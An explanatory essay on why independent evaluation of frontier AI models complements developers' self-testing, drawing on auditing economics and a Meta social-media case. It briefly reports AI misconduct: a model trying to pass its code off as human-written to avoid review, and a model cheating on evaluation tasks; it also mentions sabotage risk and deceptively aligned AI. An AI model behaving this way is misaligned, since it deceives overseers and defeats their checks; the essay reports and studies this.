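# Independent evaluation of AI models, and why developers' self-assessment is not enough

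## What is an independent evaluation of an AI model?

An independent evaluation of an AI model is a structured test or review of the model by people who do not answer to the company that built it. Most of the models evaluated are large language models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from enormous amounts of text, and the newest can write software or carry out long research tasks with little supervision. The most capable general-purpose models come from a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are known as frontier developers. These companies also do most of the testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, for example, reports that the company ran most of the evaluations in-house. Outsiders check part of this work, but how much they can check, and on whose terms, varies widely between models.

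### What there is to evaluate

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI models or of the organisations that run them. An evaluation may examine a model's capabilities, its tendencies, the safeguards around it, or the conduct of the company.

Anthropic's two June 2026 models show why it helps to distinguish what a model can do from what the public can get it to do. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share the same weights, the numbers learned in training, so they are the same underlying model. Mythos 5 is available to a small set of vetted partners with some safeguards lifted. Fable 5 is available to everyone, but separate programs called classifiers screen for requests on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology, and either block them or pass them to an older model. Testers therefore need Mythos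 5 to find the most the model can do, but to find what a member of the public could get out of it, they have to try to beat Fable 5's classifiers.

A model's tendencies are the things it does without being asked. Anthropic recorded shortcomings in Mythos 5, including an attempt to pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a second review. A model's capability score can't be used to predict how often it does such things, because a very capable model can do them rarely and a mediocre one can do them often.

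Independent evaluators can also examine the company, including whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use the model and how well it protects the weights from theft. Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside assessments as of December 2025 and found that few looked at questions like these.

Evaluators usually measure a model's capabilities with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets anyone compare one model with another. In red teaming, which is less structured, people deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm, to find its weaknesses before someone else does. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how researchers report flaws in AI systems, accepts that benchmarks make comparison easy but notes that many of the most serious risks are found through red teaming and through investigating failures in deployed systems.

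An audit is an outside check of a company's claims and practices against stated criteria, and it ends in a reported conclusion. There have been few AI audits so far. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, examines Anthropic's argument that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low, but not negligible, risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave METR unredacted drafts of the report. Brundage and colleagues count the review among the first AI audits and place it at the lowest of their four proposed grades of assurance.

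### One model from training to release

Mythos 5 is a good example because Anthropic documented its testing at length. The company saved copies of the model, called snapshots, at successive points in training and tested several of them. One was a "helpful-only" version, which had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Testers want such a version because a refusal can hide a capability. For example, a model that refuses to answer a question about viruses may still be able to answer it.

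Much of the work on biology and chemistry used panels of experts. In one exercise, which Anthropic credits to the firm Frontier Design, six biologists with doctorates each worked with a specialist in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the biologists were experts in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs outscored all three expert pairs. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

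Anthropic calls this the strongest single sign that Mythos 5 might cross a threshold in the company's safety policy. The threshold concerns whether a model can stand in for the rare specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic decided that the model fell short, but admitted that the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. Outside experts supplied some of the evidence, but Anthropic makes such decisions internally. Subject experts write up the results, colleagues comment, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision.

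A system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model, usually at release. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, published on 9 June 2026, runs to more than 300 pages. Other developers publish similar documents. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on false statements, health questions, users under 18, and whether the model exploits a weakness that the testers planted. System cards can go out of date quickly. Anthropic revised the Mythos 5 card two days after publishing it, partly to correct small errors and partly because it had already changed how one of the safeguards worked.

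Outsiders tested Mythos 5 at several points. The UK AI Security Institute was invited to test the model's hacking ability, safeguards and behaviour before release. A firm called Andon Labs also tested its behaviour, and a panel from the consultancy Deloitte did red teaming on biology. METR had access through an API, which let it send inputs to the model and read its outputs. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had tried had failed, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities because it lacked harder tasks. METR judged the results consistent with a model roughly on the existing trend, and a little extra information from Anthropic supported this judgement.

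In its system card, Anthropic describes METR's findings as consistent with its own conclusion that the model does not dramatically speed up AI research. That description is fair, but it is much weaker than independent confirmation, because METR's tests could not set an upper limit on the model's capabilities and part of the evidence came from Anthropic.

Some customers also got early access to Fable 5, and Anthropic published their feedback with the launch. After release, anyone with an account can query the model and report any flaws they find, but by then it is in use.

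Apollo Research, an evaluation company, points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently, outside tests often came shortly before public release and covered only the final version. By then, the developer's own staff may have been using the model for a long time, and some of the worst failures could happen during that internal use.

### First, second and third parties

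People who write about testing classify evaluators by how independent they are of the developer. In first-party evaluation, the developer tests its own model. An example is the automated behavioural audit in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), which puts a model through thousands of simulated scenarios. In second-party evaluation, the developer hires a contractor to do the testing. Anthropic, for example, engages paid workers through data-work platforms for safety evaluation and adversarial testing. A paid consultancy would also be a second party.

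A third-party evaluation is done by someone independent of the developer. For example, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis scores released models on an index that combines ten evaluations. Its *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* reports a score of 58 for the model, against a median of 25 for comparable models. Running the index on that model cost about $8,700, a noticeable expense for a university group or a newsroom.

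These categories lie on a spectrum, and many real cases fall between them. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, as Brundage and colleagues record. A competitor is not the developer's contractor, but it has its own commercial interests and may hesitate to set a standard that it would soon have to meet itself. METR's pre-release testing is also hard to classify, because METR belongs to no developer but can test an unreleased model only if the developer allows it.

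The outside evaluators are a mixed group:

- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test models before release, and their work has turned up safety problems that developers then fixed.
- METR, a nonprofit in California, measures how well models manage long and difficult tasks on their own, especially AI research.
- Apollo Research (2024) described its focus as "deceptively aligned" AI, meaning systems that only appear to share their developers' aims.
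- SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tests what models know about dangerous biology.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, builds tools for examining how AI systems behave.
- Academic researchers write many of the benchmarks that everyone else uses, and probe released models for flaws.
- Journalists investigate systems in use, as reporters at ProPublica did in 2016 with a score that American courts used to predict reoffending.
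- Consumer groups, such as Common Sense Media in the United States, rate finished products for the families who use them.

### Four senses of "independent"

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) calls an evaluation independent when the evaluators can use their own judgement in choosing methods and interpreting results, and can communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the resources. It adds that evaluators need the means to run and repeat their tests, and to continue as new models are released. Four simpler questions cover most of this demanding definition: who pays, who chooses the tests, who controls access and who controls publication. The same evaluation can be more independent in some of these respects than in others.

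When people consider whether an evaluator is independent, most think first of payment. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, so it was independent of the developer in this respect. Many evaluators, however, have contracts with the companies they assess.

Evaluators can have more or less control over the tests. METR picked the five tasks it used on Opus 5.5, including a contest to train a small language model quickly. Three weeks earlier, when METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, it could choose its questions but depended on Anthropic for most of the answers. It ran a few tests of its own and relied mainly on background knowledge of earlier models and on what Anthropic told it: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff.

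Adan and colleagues found a related split among governments. In a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, researchers at Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and its main testing, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. In the cases Adan and colleagues studied, evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the computing power, funding or model access had partial independence at best.

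Control over access gives a developer power over evaluators even when no money changes hands. METR had ten business days with Opus 5.5, and Anthropic could have offered fewer, or none. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the UK AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models, though it had tested Mythos 5 that summer. As a government body with public money and its own staff, the institute is about as financially independent as an evaluator can be, but that does not guarantee it access. In Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), a CalMatters story, the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan recalls evaluators telling her that they have to be careful "because we want them to let us back in".

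Control of publication is harder to see from outside. METR drafted its summary of the Opus 5.5 work, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final version. OpenAI's terms for GPT-5.6 Sol were stricter. METR (2026) worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. METR still reported that it had caught the model cheating on its tasks at a higher rate than any public model it had evaluated in the same set-up. A right of approval therefore does not always keep unfavorable findings from being published, but a reader who sees only the approved text cannot tell whether anything else was removed.

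Evaluators can avoid many of these constraints by waiting until a model is public and any customer can query it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's capability tests of such models. But evaluators who wait lose the chance to catch problems before release.

### What the argument for outside evaluation claims

The claim is that developers' tests are necessary but cannot by themselves justify public trust. People who argue about evaluation often overlook one part of this claim.

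Developers' tests are necessary because nobody else can run most of them. The company has every snapshot of the model, the version without refusals, the model's internals and the staff who use it daily. Brundage and colleagues want far more outside auditing than exists, but they still describe such auditing as a complement to internal safety work. An outside evaluator with ten days and an API connection could not replace that work. METR, for example, depended on information from Anthropic.

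The other half concerns what someone outside the company has reason to believe. Someone who reads in a system card that a risk is "low" cannot see which tests the company left out, or how evenly divided the internal debate was. The judgement may be sound, but the company also earns money from the release, and a reader with no other evidence cannot tell whether that influenced the judgement. Brundage and colleagues argue that companies lack credibility, while outsiders who may be free of conflicts of interest lack the companies' access.

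The case for independent evaluation doesn't depend on developers being dishonest, and an outside test isn't necessarily a good one. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group that sees real benefits in outside assessment, concedes in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to measure. The claim that self-assessment is not enough could turn out to be wrong, or much less important than its supporters think. If developers' published results nearly always held up when outsiders checked them, a reader could reasonably trust the next set unchecked. Independence would also add very little if the outside tests were too crude to catch a developer's mistakes.

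## Why can a developer misjudge its own model?

A developer can misjudge its own model even if all its staff are honest. They may lean towards the answer that allows a release, choose unsuitable tests, publish the best of several results, or miss problems that nobody on the team would think to look for. Customers who can't check an evaluation also can't easily reward a company for doing it well. These problems often occur together but have different causes, and an outside evaluator removes only some of them.

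### Judgement calls under pressure to release

A developer earns nothing from a model until customers can use it, and a competitor may release one first. Forum AI's *AI Companies Can’t Grade Their Own Homework* argues that when companies evaluate themselves, the pressure to ship will usually win. Forum AI has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it builds independent evaluations. The paper also doesn't measure how AI staff behave, and accounting offers better evidence.

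Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five invented cases, each involving a question that accounting rules did not clearly settle. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those hired by the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, and those working for the investor 21%. The difference is modest, but the auditors knew the cases were hypothetical and didn't have to justify their answers to anyone. They also had reason to watch for bias in their own answers. The consent form had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title, and all of them had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a criminal conviction.

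To test whether the auditors' bias was deliberate, Moore and colleagues had 112 members of the public act as buyers, sellers and their agents in the sale of a fictional company. The agents first valued the company publicly, then gave a valuation that only the experimenter saw, and earned a bonus if this private figure was close to that of a panel of experts. The private figures were still biased towards the agent's own side, which suggests that the agents believed them. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls this kind of process "moral seduction", in which professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

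AI developers face similar questions when they decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic's judgment about Mythos 5 and biological weapons was close, and a small bias could change the answer in such a case. However, the effect could be larger or smaller among developers than among auditors. An AI company's staff have much more at stake in a release than the auditors had in a questionnaire, but they may also care more about getting the answer right.

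### Choosing the test

At a 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, criticised the standard practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Whoever writes a test also sets its conditions, such as how long the model may work, which tools it has and how many attempts count.

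Developers want high scores for usefulness and low scores for danger. Suppose an engineer spends a month improving the set-up for a programming benchmark and an afternoon on the set-up for a test of bioweapons knowledge. The model will probably do better on the first test and worse on the second than if the engineer had split the time equally. Even if both scores are reported accurately, together they would make the model look more useful and less dangerous than it is.

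The choice of questions can also bias a result. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, imagine two models that can each solve half the tasks in some field. If a tester keeps only tasks that the first model solves and the second fails, the first scores 100% and the second zero, although they are equally able. A milder form of this bias affected Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known set of very hard questions. Its organisers kept questions that five chosen models had all failed, which put those five at a disadvantage against any newer model. Wohnig and colleagues stress that such bias can be unintentional. A developer's staff could favour their own model by checking for faulty questions mainly among those it got wrong.

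Gelman and Loken (2013) point out in *The garden of forking paths* that researchers can mislead themselves even if they run only one analysis, when they choose it after seeing the data. They would have chosen a different analysis if the data had come out differently, so they had many chances to find something.

### Publishing the best of several results

Suppose a company has ten equally capable versions of a model, each of which would average 70% on a benchmark over many runs. Scores on single runs vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points, so about two-thirds of them fall between 68 and 72. The company tests each version once, releases the one with the highest score and publishes that score.

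If the errors are independent and follow the usual bell curve, the expected value of the highest of *n* scores, measured in standard deviations above the true average, is

*n* ∫ *x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)^(*n*−1) d*x*

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at *x* and Φ is the share of the curve lying below *x*. For ten versions this comes to about 1.54 standard deviations, or 3.1 points, so the company will on average publish a score of 73.1 for a model whose true level is 70. The published score is too low only if all ten versions score below 70, which happens once in 1,024 times.

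The inflation grows slowly with the number of versions, from about 1.7 points with three versions to 3.1 with ten and 5.0 with a hundred. For ten versions and this much noise, 3.1 points is a high estimate. The inflation would be smaller if the versions tended to get the same questions wrong. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, ten versions would give about 2.2 points. The inflation would also be smaller if some versions really were better, because part of the winner's lead would then be real.

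Releasing the best version is sound engineering. The company's mistake in this example is to use the same score both to choose a version and to report its performance. The company could avoid this by testing the chosen version again on fresh questions and publishing only the second score, which would average 70.

Selective reporting does more harm when a test is meant to stop a release. Suppose a test catches a dangerous model 70% of the time. A company that runs it once on such a model has a 30% chance of a false pass. If the company can make three independent attempts and report any pass, the test catches the model all three times with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so the chance of a reported pass rises to about 66%.

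If a developer runs a safety test several times and reports only the best result, a reader who doesn't know about the extra attempts will give the pass too much weight. If one model in ten is dangerous, safe models always pass, and dangerous models pass about 30% of attempts, then a pass on a single attempt lowers the probability of danger from 10% to about 3%. A pass from the best of three attempts lowers it only to about 7%.

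An honest team could easily end up rerunning a test until the model passes. When a model fails, an engineer looks for a fault in the test and often finds a real one, such as a broken tool or a badly worded question. The engineer fixes it and runs the test again. When the model passes, nobody looks for a fault that might have helped it pass. Repeating a test is good practice if every failure counts. Three independent attempts would then miss the dangerous model less than 3% of the time.

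### What nobody on the team would think to look for

Developers never test for some problems. Longpre (2025), in *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, praises the companies' internal teams but argues that general-purpose AI has too many possible flaws for them to cover. Longpre estimated that about a billion people were using these systems, in tens of languages, and that the teams probably lacked a fluent speaker of each language. The teams may also lack a lawyer or doctor who would notice when a plausible answer is dangerous.

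Adding testers helps only if they notice different things. If ten testers each miss 30% of flaws, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss a given flaw is about 6 in a million. If they all miss the same flaws, perhaps because none of them speaks the language in which those flaws appear, the chance is still 30%. People who built a model together are likely to share assumptions about how others will use it.

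Developers know about this problem and can reduce it. At the Stanford workshop, Victoria Westerhoff, who led Microsoft's internal red team, said diverse testing requires diverse teams, and described bringing in colleagues from across Microsoft and outside experts on particular harms. But the developer still has to work out which experts it is missing, and a team can't easily list what it doesn't know.

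### Buyers who cannot check quality

If customers could tell good testing from bad, they could choose the more careful companies, and developers would have a strong reason to correct their own biases. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) used the second-hand car market to show that when buyers can't judge quality, bad products can drive out good ones.

In Akerlof's model, the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Each owner knows the quality of their own car and values it at that amount. Buyers value any car at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to be sold. But buyers can see only the price. At a price of 1, only the owners of cars worth less than 1 will sell. The average quality on offer is 0.5, which buyers value at 0.75, so they won't pay 1. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the better of the remaining cars then leave the market. At any price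 *p*, the average quality is *p*/2, which buyers value at only three-quarters of *p*, so no car is sold, even though everyone could have gained from trading.

The result in this model holds even if no seller lies, because buyers can't tell the cars apart and the owner of a good car can't prove its quality. The same could apply to safety testing. If two companies' system cards both report low risk, a customer may be unable to tell which company spent six months looking for problems and which spent two weeks. The careful company then does more work but gains little extra trust.

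The comparison has limits, because the market for AI has not collapsed. Customers can judge whether a model writes good code, and they pay for models that do. Akerlof's argument applies to the qualities they can't observe, such as how often a model deceives its users or how much it would help a terrorist. Even fully informed customers may not pay for improvements in some of these qualities, because the victims would be other people. Better evaluation alone would not fix that, but it would give governments and insurers evidence to act on.

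### The case for letting developers judge their own models

The strongest advantage of self-assessment is that internal teams have expertise in the product, in addition to deeper access. Westerhoff has found that understanding a product well helps testers understand its potential harms, and other institutions may not be able to replace that expertise. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Forum AI, argues that companies cannot credibly evaluate their own products. But it calls many of their self-evaluations methodologically sophisticated, and adds that regulators rarely have the expertise to design good criteria themselves.

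Developers can also work faster than outsiders. They can test a snapshot on the day they save it, change the training and test again, while an outsider must first negotiate access and may then have only a short time with the model. Some findings are also dangerous to share, so a team that discovers, for example, how to make a model give detailed help with a pathogen has good reason to tell as few people as possible. That danger limits which outsiders can take part and what they can publish, but it isn't a reason to exclude all of them.

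Companies may also have financial reasons to be careful. Akerlof listed institutions that counteract the lemons problem, including guarantees, licensing and brand names, which let disappointed customers retaliate by buying less in future. *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* (Rasmusen, 1989) describes a model by the economists Klein and Leffler in which sellers keep quality high because they expect profitable sales later. A company that hopes to sell AI for decades would be foolish to ruin its name with one bad release. But customers can only punish failures that they eventually notice and trace to the right company. Reputation therefore protects better against a chatbot that gives obviously bad advice than against a slight bias spread over millions of conversations, or a catastrophe so rare that no company has yet built a record of avoiding it.

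Liability could partly solve this problem, because a developer that had to pay for the harm its model caused would have a reason to test it honestly. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considers products such as cars, whose quality is too costly to verify but whose breakdowns are easy to see. A seller who knows that a car is sound can offer a full warranty cheaply, so buyers can treat a partial warranty as a bad sign. However, Grossman assumes that the chance of a breakdown depends only on the product's quality. When someone uses an AI model to commit fraud, the harm depends on the criminal as well as the developer, and it may be hard to prove what the model contributed. A developer also can't pay for damage that exceeds what the company is worth.

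One argument for self-assessment is that letting a regulator see every test can lead a company to test less. Herresthal (2022), in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, models a company and a regulator who both want an unsafe product off the market, but the regulator has the higher safety standard. If the regulator currently favours leaving a drug on sale and can see every test, the company may stop testing early, because one more weak sign of danger could make the regulator withdraw a drug that the company still thinks is good enough. In private, the company can keep testing without that risk. If it finds proof of danger, it discloses it and the drug is withdrawn, which benefits both. If it stays silent, the regulator can infer that the drug at least meets the company's own standard.

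In Herresthal's model, private testing benefits both the company and the regulator when their standards are far apart, but it hurts the regulator when their standards are close, because the company would then have done just as much testing in the open. *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results*, another theoretical paper, also finds that mandatory disclosure can do harm, because a biased researcher whose efforts nobody can see has to do more research to prove honesty, and the extra research can benefit society.

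These results are a serious objection to requiring developers to publish every internal test, but a much weaker one to outside testing, because an outsider with its own access can look for problems the developer would rather not investigate. Herresthal's result also depends on the company wanting to withdraw a product it knows is unsafe.

### Why silence doesn't always give away bad news

Another economic argument is that companies don't need to be forced to publish bad results, because buyers will assume the worst if they don't publish. Grossman illustrates this with a seller of apples in closed boxes. Each box holds up to 100 apples, the seller knows how many are inside, and false labels are impossible. If the label reads "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. If there is no label, the buyer concludes that the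 box is empty. Every seller with at least one apple therefore does best by printing the exact number.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a more general version. A salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can withhold any of them but can't falsify them. Buyers assume the worst about whatever is missing, so the salesman reveals everything that matters to them. If this applied to AI and a developer published its model's results on hacking but not on biology, readers would assume that the biology results were terrible. Any developer with mediocre results would then publish them to avoid that suspicion.

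This may work fairly well for a famous benchmark that every competitor reports, since readers will notice a missing score. But Milgrom's proof requires that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Outsiders usually can't verify that for an AI developer, because they don't know how many versions it tested, how many times it ran each test, or which experiments it began and dropped.

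In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) offers theories of why managers keep quiet. One is that investors can't be sure the manager has any information to disclose. Suppose half of all models have a certain flaw, and half of all developers, chosen at random, have tested for it with a perfectly accurate test. Developers with good results publish them. The silent group then contains the quarter of all developers who got bad results and the half who never ran the test. Silence raises the probability of a flaw from 50% to about 67%, which is far from the certainty that Grossman's buyers reach. Outsiders can't tell a developer with a bad result from one that never tested.

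Even when readers know how much evidence exists, a company can choose which parts to show. Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only a few of the salesman's facts, and finds that the salesman will present the most favourable ones. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) tested this experimentally in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*. One player knew the truth and held genuine but imperfect clues to it. This player could show one clue, or in some versions three, to a second player, who had to guess the truth. The first player gained from a high guess and the second from an accurate one. The first player held 10 clues, 50 clues, or only as many as they could show.

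With the larger sets, the first players rarely needed to stay silent to hide anything, because they could nearly always find favourable clues to show. The second players became more sceptical as the set grew, but they remained too optimistic. A minority of the first players held back their best clues when the truth was bad, so some people avoid misleading others even when they would benefit from it. All the players knew how many clues there were, whereas readers of a system card seldom know how many test results a developer has. Farina and colleagues also found that forcing players to show a fixed number of clues would have done little when the sets were large. By the same reasoning, requiring developers to publish ten safety results would achieve little if they could choose which ten.

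In the example of the ten versions, readers could subtract 3.1 points from the score of 73.1 if they knew that the company had picked the best of ten, but they can't tell that from the score alone. A complete log of the tests would show it, but someone outside the company would have to check that the log was complete.

### What an outside evaluator changes

An evaluator that gains nothing from a release doesn't have the developer's main conflict of interest, though a contract with the developer or a need for future access can bring some of it back. Outsiders also have their own interests. A researcher or campaigner may get more attention for finding a dangerous flaw than for finding nothing. If a test gives a false alarm on a safe model 10% of the time, an evaluator who runs it three times independently and reports any failure has a 27% chance of raising a false alarm.

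An outside evaluator avoids selective reporting only if it settles its methods in advance and publishes whatever it finds. Even then, the public can get a selective picture if the developer decides which outside reports are released, because picking the most favourable of ten evaluators is much like picking the best of ten versions. An outsider that chooses its own tests doesn't depend on the developer's choices, but it can still make the mistakes that Gelman and Loken describe. Wohnig and colleagues point out that when an outside organisation keeps its benchmark private, everyone else must trust how it selected the questions.

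Outside evaluators can also help with the lemons problem, but only if customers can tell rigorous ones from careless ones. Akerlof noted that schools can certify a worker's talents only if employers find the schools credible. At the Stanford workshop, Lama Ahmad of OpenAI said that the field had no clear framework for deciding which outside evaluators were trustworthy, and in which areas. Without such a framework, a developer could choose a lenient evaluator and get nearly the same credit.

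Adding an outside tester helps when the outsider and the developer make different mistakes. If each misses a dangerous model 30% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and either can stop the release, both will miss it only 9% of the time. The figure stays at 30% if the outsider runs the developer's test with the same blind spots, whether in addition to the developer or instead of it.

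## What followed when social media companies controlled the research?

Social media companies hold most of the evidence about how their products affect people. Every user sees a different feed, so an outsider can't find out what millions of people saw unless the company supplies the data or users volunteer it. The best-documented case is Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram and was called Facebook until October 2021. A leak and several lawsuits have exposed far more of its internal research than of its competitors'.

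### Research that stayed inside the company

In August 2021 two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, asked Facebook for its research on young people's mental health. The company sent six pages that included none of its own studies. A month later the Wall Street Journal began publishing documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied before leaving. *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) quoted the company's researchers, who had written on a slide that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls.

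Facebook objected that the figure covered only girls who already had such worries. Its survey had asked about twelve problems, and on the other eleven, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who struggled said that Instagram helped than said it hurt. Some of the research also relied on only about 40 teenagers. These objections are fair, and a survey like this can't establish cause, because it asks teenagers to judge for themselves what made them feel worse. But outsiders could weigh the objections only because the research leaked. Facebook released two of the slide decks, with its own comments, about two weeks after the Journal's first stories.

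A study that Meta stopped in 2020 is harder to dismiss, because it was an experiment. In a project code-named Mercury, Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to test what happened when people stopped using Facebook for a week. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) describes what lawyers for American school districts found in documents that Meta had to hand over. People who stopped reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta published nothing and called off further work. One employee allegedly insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison, and another worried that staying silent would resemble what the tobacco industry had done. The lawyers also allege that Meta later told Congress it had no way to quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. The documents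 were not yet public, so readers had only the passages the lawyers had chosen.

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, replied that the method was flawed. In the fuller statement that LegalReader quotes, he described Mercury as a pilot to test whether the design could overcome "expectation effects", and said the study ended because it couldn't. Expectation effects are a real problem in this kind of study. A drug trial can give half its patients a dummy pill, but people who quit Facebook know they have quit, and those who have read that Facebook is bad for them may report feeling better for that reason alone.

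Researchers can still publish a result with that caveat attached. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues did so the same year in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020). They had paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks and found a small improvement in well-being. Outsiders can't tell whether Meta would have found the same fault in Mercury if people had felt worse without Facebook.

More recently, Jason Sattizahn, who did research on virtual reality at Meta, told the Senate in written answers that the company's own data showed that people using its headsets overwhelmingly ignored the parental supervision tools (Sattizahn, 2025). He said Meta's spokespeople still kept citing those tools in public as proof that it protected children. This is one former insider's account, but the claim is specific, and anyone with the usage figures could easily check it.

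### The trials of 2026

Thousands of families, school districts and governments have sued Meta and its competitors, alleging that they designed their apps to addict children. The first two verdicts came in March 2026, a day apart. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that a New Mexico jury found that Meta's platforms harm children's mental health and safety, and set a penalty of $375 million. A Los Angeles jury then decided that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted as a child. It awarded her $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta has appealed the Los Angeles verdict and said it would appeal the New Mexico one. It maintains that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app".

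Few of the later cases have reached a jury. According to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026), the next two teenagers due for trial settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district settled with every company it had sued. At the end of October, Meta settled with two more teenagers as their trial was starting, leaving Snap, which owns Snapchat, as the only defendant.

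The largest case ended in August, in the second week of a federal trial brought by four states, when Meta agreed to a settlement of up to about $18 billion with nearly every US state and territory. Roughly $12.7 billion is guaranteed over a decade, according to Reuters' *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026), and the rest is due only if competitors accept similar limits and payments. Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to a default limit of two hours a day for teenagers, a block from midnight to 6 a.m. and hidden "like" counts. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General Over Alleged Harms*, notes that the judge has approved the deal and calls it a ten-year experiment because Meta's obligations expire after ten years.

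*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the settlement requires Meta and a committee of state attorneys general to agree on an independent auditor, who has access to raw data, internal documents and staff, and can take concerns straight to the committee. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, welcomed the auditor but pointed out that the states apparently have to keep the reports confidential. If so, parents and independent scientists would still depend on other people's summaries of the evidence.

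### How large is the harm?

None of these outcomes establishes how much social media harms teenagers in general. The Los Angeles jury decided one woman's case. A settlement decides even less, because it sets no precedent and leaves the central question open, as the law professor Matthias Kettemann observes in Leibniz-HBI's *Record Fine and New Social Media Guidelines for Meta*.

Researchers disagree about the risks social media poses to children. IPIE's *Landmark Meta Ruling Highlights Power of Scientific Consensus on Online Child Safety*, from an international panel that reviews research on the information environment, presents one of the court victories as the product of a scientific consensus on those risks. In December 2023, a committee of the US National Academies found that the research did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population,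 though it accepted that particular features can hurt particular children.

The best experiments find small average effects, at least in adults. Before the 2020 US election, Meta and a group of outside academics paid tens of thousands of people to stop using Facebook or Instagram. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) compared those who stayed away for six weeks with those who stayed away for one. The longer break improved a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. The Facebook improvement would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. An average this small could still hide serious harm to a minority, and results in adults may not hold for 13-year-olds.

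In the same year as Mercury, Meta took part in a much larger experiment of the same kind, whose results were published. Outside academics were co-authors, and Meta had agreed in advance that it could not veto their findings. The effects were small. If Mercury's effects were equally small, Meta lost far more by hiding them than it would have lost by publishing them.

Even the changes in the August settlement lack good evidence. Catherine Sebastian, who leads on mental health evidence at the research charity Wellcome, told the Science Media Centre that robust independent evaluations would be needed to show that measures such as hiding likes prevent harm. The evaluators will need data from Meta.

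### Tools that Facebook took away

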